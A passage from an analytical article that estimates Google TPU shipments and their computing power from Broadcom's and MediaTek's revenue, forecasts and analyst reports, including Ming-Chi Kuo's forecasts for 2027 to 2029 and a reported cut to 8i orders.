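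Broadcom's revenue offers a check. Tan said on the September call that Broadcom sells $20–30 billion of products per gigawatt. On the same call, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon got only $11–12 billion by dividing Broadcom's sales targets by its customers' plans. If XPUs make up 73% of either amount, as they did of the summer's AI revenue, and the 800,000 TPUs cost $9.6 billion, the results are:

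| Based on | Power per TPU | Power for 800,000 TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | over 1,000 watts | over 0.8 gigawatts |
| Tan's $20–30 billion per gigawatt | 550–820 watts | 0.44–0.66 gigawatts |
| Rasgon's $11–12 billion per gigawatt | 1,370–1,490 watts | 1.1–1.2 gigawatts |

Tan's range is the hardest to believe. In June, Broadcom forecast $100 billion of AI chip sales in 2027 from more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Broadcom shares tumble after its AI chip forecast disappoints investors*. That is at most $10 billion per gigawatt, so a range of 0.8 to 1.2 gigawatts seems reasonable for the summer's TPUs.

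At the same power per chip, Anthropic's gigawatt would run about 670,000 to 1 million Ironwoods, between a fifth and a third of the roughly 3.1 million TPUs that Broadcom seems likely to ship in 2026. SemiAnalysis counted only about 400,000 Ironwoods that Anthropic was buying outright, so either the gigawatt includes chips that Anthropic rents from Google or Anthropic has bought more since.

### What delays the chips

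Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom could "ship significantly more," but he doubted that customers would always be able to deploy the chips on time. He said Broadcom's forecasts allowed for this.

Broadcom itself faces delays from shortages of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates, the layered bases that connect a packaged chip to its circuit board. It plans to start making substrates at its own factory in Singapore in fiscal 2027.

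Customers face other delays after the chips arrive. They must find most of the ordinary memory for their servers themselves, and Millward reports that the memory shortage can delay their use of Broadcom's products. They also need finished buildings with enough electricity. Tan called land, power and the building's shell more than a big concern, because they determine when the capacity becomes available, and construction takes a long time.

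A substrate shortage lowers Epoch AI's estimate because it reduces Broadcom's revenue. An unfinished building doesn't affect the estimate unless the customer also postpones delivery, so shipments could double in a quarter while the number of working TPUs grew much more slowly.

Money is another constraint, at least for the AI developers. In June, Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion was for Anthropic's gigawatt of Ironwoods, and deployment was under way by September. Broadcom disclosed in April that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027, but Verdict reports that Anthropic's use of it depends on its continued commercial performance.

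### Why the next quarter is unlikely to bring another doubling

Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion for the quarter that ended on November 1, 30% more than in the summer quarter. It may have done slightly better, since its summer AI revenue was $16.7 billion against a forecast of $16 billion. Beating the new forecast by the same proportion would raise growth to about 36%.

Broadcom is scheduled to publish the results on December 9 (Broadcom, 2026). Until then, any count of the autumn's TPUs has to start from the forecast.

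If XPUs remain at 73% of AI revenue and TPUs at 78% of XPU revenue, Google and Anthropic spent about $12.4 billion on TPUs in the autumn. How much computing power this bought depends on how quickly Broadcom moved from Ironwood to the 8i, and on the 8i's uncertain 8-bit speed. The table assumes $12,000 for an Ironwood and $16,000 for an 8i:

| Spending on TPUs | Number of TPUs | Computing power if an 8i is 5.1 H100e | Computing power if an 8i is 2.55 H100e |
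|---|---|---|---|
| All on Ironwood | 1.03 million | 2.4 million H100e | 2.4 million H100e |
| Half on the 8i | 0.90 million | 3.2 million H100e | 2.2 million H100e |
| All on the 8i | 0.77 million | 3.9 million H100e | 2.0 million H100e |

Another doubling would mean 4 million H100e. Even at the 8i's higher rating, Broadcom would have to stop shipping Ironwoods, but Tan said it would speed up its Ironwood deliveries to Anthropic. Even if the 8i costs only $14,000, it would have to account for about three-quarters of the spending. Growth of 10% to 60% is more plausible, and the number of chips could even level off because the 8i costs more.

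XPU sales may grow slightly faster than AI revenue as a whole. Broadcom expects its company-wide gross margin to fall from 75% to 73%. Its chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, attributed the drop to a larger share of XPUs and the growing amount of memory in them. Margins of 59% on XPUs and 79% on other chips fit the spring and summer results. If those margins and the software margin stay the same, the forecast implies XPU revenue of about $17 billion, up 39%, compared with growth of 88% in the summer. But the summer margin was a percentage point higher than Broadcom had predicted. If that happened again, the same calculation would give $15.2 billion, up 25%.

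### Broadcom's targets for 2027 and 2028

Broadcom has raised its forecast for AI revenue in fiscal 2026 from $56 billion to $58 billion and expects about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, cash.ch also reports. Revenue would therefore double about once a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter. Starting from $21.7 billion in the autumn quarter, AI revenue would have to grow by an average of only 12% a quarter to total $115 billion in fiscal 2027. Reaching $230 billion the year after would require growth of about 23% a quarter.

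Tan explained the targets with deployment plans for each of the largest customers:

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 gigawatt of Ironwood | 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i | 10 gigawatts more |
| OpenAI | First shipments of Jalapeño | 1.3 gigawatts | Over 5 gigawatts |
| Meta | First production shipments of its next chip | Part of 3 gigawatts | Rest of the 3 gigawatts |
| Google | Ironwood and TPU 8i | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs |

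Anthropic would become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027, ahead of Google, which designed the chips. Broadcom's TPU sales would then be a weaker measure of Google's own computing power than they are now.

The plans add up to about 30 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028. Millward quotes Tan as having "a pretty high degree of confidence" that Broadcom will ship $350 billion of AI chips over the two years, though Tan says customers may not have deployed all 30 gigawatts in that time.

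When asked whether the 2027 figure could go higher, Tan complained that analysts raise whatever number Broadcom gives, so he has a reason to keep the targets cautious. Broadcom said it had secured the supplies for both years and that demand for 2027 exceeded its target. The target is therefore a fairly credible estimate of what Broadcom can build, as long as its customers' construction keeps pace. Broadcom doesn't plan to update these figures every quarter, so the December results may not include new ones.

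### MediaTek starts shipping the TPU 8t

Epoch AI's estimate covers only Broadcom, but this made almost no difference in the May-to-August quarter because MediaTek's first AI accelerator began shipping in September (Blackwood 2026, *MediaTek’s Q3’26 financial results*). From the autumn onward, a count of Broadcom's TPUs will leave out a growing part of Google's program.

MediaTek's chip is the TPU 8t, though some spring reports mixed up the two suppliers' chips. Reports also disagree on the name of MediaTek's successor to the 8t. udn's *Counterpoint：聯發科2028將吃下四分之一AI ASIC伺服器運算市場* calls it the "8i", while ServerNews' *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC*, reporting on the same research, calls it the 8e. In September, Tan settled which supplier makes which chip by saying that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, which had been in development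 for longer.

Counterpoint Research thinks Google brought in MediaTek mainly to save money on memory. Broadcom buys the high-bandwidth memory for its TPUs and, according to Counterpoint, adds 15–20% to the cost. An 8i has 288 GB, so at Epoch AI's price of $10–20 per GB the markup would be roughly $430 to $1,150 per chip. For the 8t, Google buys the memory and designs the computing die, and MediaTek supplies the die that handles the chip's connections.

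If Counterpoint is right about the markup, the 8i probably sells for less than $16,000. That price assumes a 60% margin on the 8i's extra 96 GB of memory. With a markup of 15–20%, the extra memory would add only $1,100 to $2,300 to Ironwood's $12,000. Thuener also said that growing memory content lowers Broadcom's margins, which suggests that Broadcom earns less on memory than on the rest of the chip.

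MediaTek's sales forecasts have risen quickly:

- Jacobs, in *MediaTek is shifting from smartphone chips toward a billion-dollar bet on AI*, gives an early forecast of about $1 billion from custom AI chips in 2026.
- By July 31, MediaTek expected $2 billion for the year. It also aimed for 15–20% of a custom-chip market that it put at $80 billion in 2027, according to Liu (2026), in *MediaTek eyes high-single-digit revenue growth, 20% ASIC share by 2027*. That would be $12–16 billion.
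- Blackwood reports that MediaTek now expects $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026 alone and about $16 billion in 2027, the top of its earlier range.

MediaTek's revenue excludes memory, so dividing it by Broadcom's prices would badly undercount the chips. Counterpoint forecast in the spring that MediaTek would ship about 400,000 TPUs in 2026. At that volume, revenue of $2 to $2.5 billion would be $5,000 to $6,250 per chip, about half the price of an Ironwood. At the same revenue per chip, $16 billion in 2027 would mean about 2.6 to 3.2 million TPUs.

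### Ming-Chi Kuo's forecast for 2027 to 2029

Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who surveys companies in the electronics supply chain, expects even more. Asianet Newsable reports Kuo's mid-November estimates of total TPU shipments, and udn's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠* gives MediaTek's share of them. The last column follows from the other two if Broadcom supplies the rest:

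| Year | All TPUs | MediaTek's share | Broadcom's TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8–9 million | 45–50% | 4.0–5.0 million |
| 2028 | 14–15 million | 50–55% | 6.3–7.5 million |
| 2029 | 16–18 million | 55–60% | 6.4–8.1 million |

If MediaTek ships 400,000 TPUs in 2026 and Broadcom ships 3.1 million, MediaTek's share would be 11%. Kuo expects Broadcom's shipments to keep growing until at least 2028, while its share falls from almost 90% to about half within a year.

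MediaTek's own revenue target suggests a slower change than Kuo's figures do. At 2026 prices, the $16 billion target would equal sales of 2.6 to 3.2 million TPUs, while Kuo's figures for 2027 imply 3.6 to 4.5 million. Both could be right if MediaTek's revenue per chip falls to about $3,600 to $4,400 in 2027, or if Kuo counts chips before MediaTek has sold them.

The shares would also differ if measured in H100e. Tom's Hardware gives the 8t a peak of 12.6 petaflops with 4-bit numbers. Its 8-bit speed should be half of that, or about 3.2 H100e. With Broadcom and MediaTek each supplying half of the chips, MediaTek would provide 38% of the computing power if an 8i is 5.1 H100e and 55% if it is 2.55.

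Kuo also expects most of the TPUs to go to other companies. From 2028, Google would mainly use ninth-generation TPUs for its own computing, and most eighth-generation TPUs would go to AI developers. Kuo estimates that OpenAI will want about 12 million 8t chips over 2028 and 2029, and Anthropic about 14 million 8i chips. Together, these would make up about 80–87% of the TPUs in Kuo's forecast for those two years.

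These forecasts can change a lot in a short time. Jacobs reported that Google was aiming for 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Kuo's figure for 2028 is about twice as high. Counterpoint forecasts nearly 5 million MediaTek TPUs in 2028, also well below the 7 to 8 million that Kuo's numbers imply.

Google plans to use EMIB-T, a new packaging method from Intel, for later TPUs. In the spring, Counterpoint saw it as the main risk to its forecast, because Intel was still testing it and mass production would not start before late 2027. Kuo also expects packaging capacity to be limited at first, and therefore thinks the eighth generation will still make up most shipments in 2029. MediaTek has rejected rumors of a delay. It told investors that its main customer's second project was on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2028, according to Liu (2026), in *MediaTek pins second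 ASIC project and customer to 2028*.

### Has Google cut its 8i orders?

On November 20, Kuo reported that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of Broadcom's 8i series by about 1 million chips, or 20%. Most of the cut was to the 8i Max, a more expensive version, according to Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026). Kuo said Google planned to take more 8t chips from MediaTek instead, but had not settled the details.

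Kuo linked the change to Google's decision to prioritize computing power for developing its most advanced models. When chips and electricity are both scarce, more 8t chips for training means fewer 8i chips for serving users. So a smaller 8i order would not necessarily mean that Google wants less computing power overall.

The report comes from one analyst's survey, and Google hasn't announced such a cut. According to *Broadcom Aktie Prognose*, neither company had commented publicly by November 26, and finanzen.at's *What to Watch When Broadcom Reports on Dec. 9* (2026) says neither had confirmed the report. Broadcom's shares fell 12% on the day the report appeared, which shows how seriously investors took it but isn't evidence that it was true. Other chip companies' shares were also under pressure that day.

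A cut of 1 million chips, or 20%, implies an earlier plan for about 5 million, as tradingcenter.it points out, and a new one for about 4 million. These figures match the two ends of Kuo's mid-November range for Broadcom. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of 8i in 2027. If that took all 4 million chips, each would have to use 1,250 watts, and none would be left for Google. Either an 8i uses considerably more power than that, or part of Anthropic's deployment will have to wait until 2028.

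A million fewer chips at $14,000 to $16,000 each would reduce Broadcom's revenue by $14 to $16 billion, or 12–14% of its fiscal 2027 target. The loss could be larger because the 8i Max costs more. But the target may already have allowed for a cut. If XPUs stay at 73% of AI revenue, they would make up about $84 billion of the $115 billion target. Five million 8i chips would bring in $70 to $80 billion, leaving only $4 to $14 billion for all other XPUs, including OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts. Four million would leave $20 to $28 billion, which fits better with Tan's plans for OpenAI and Meta.
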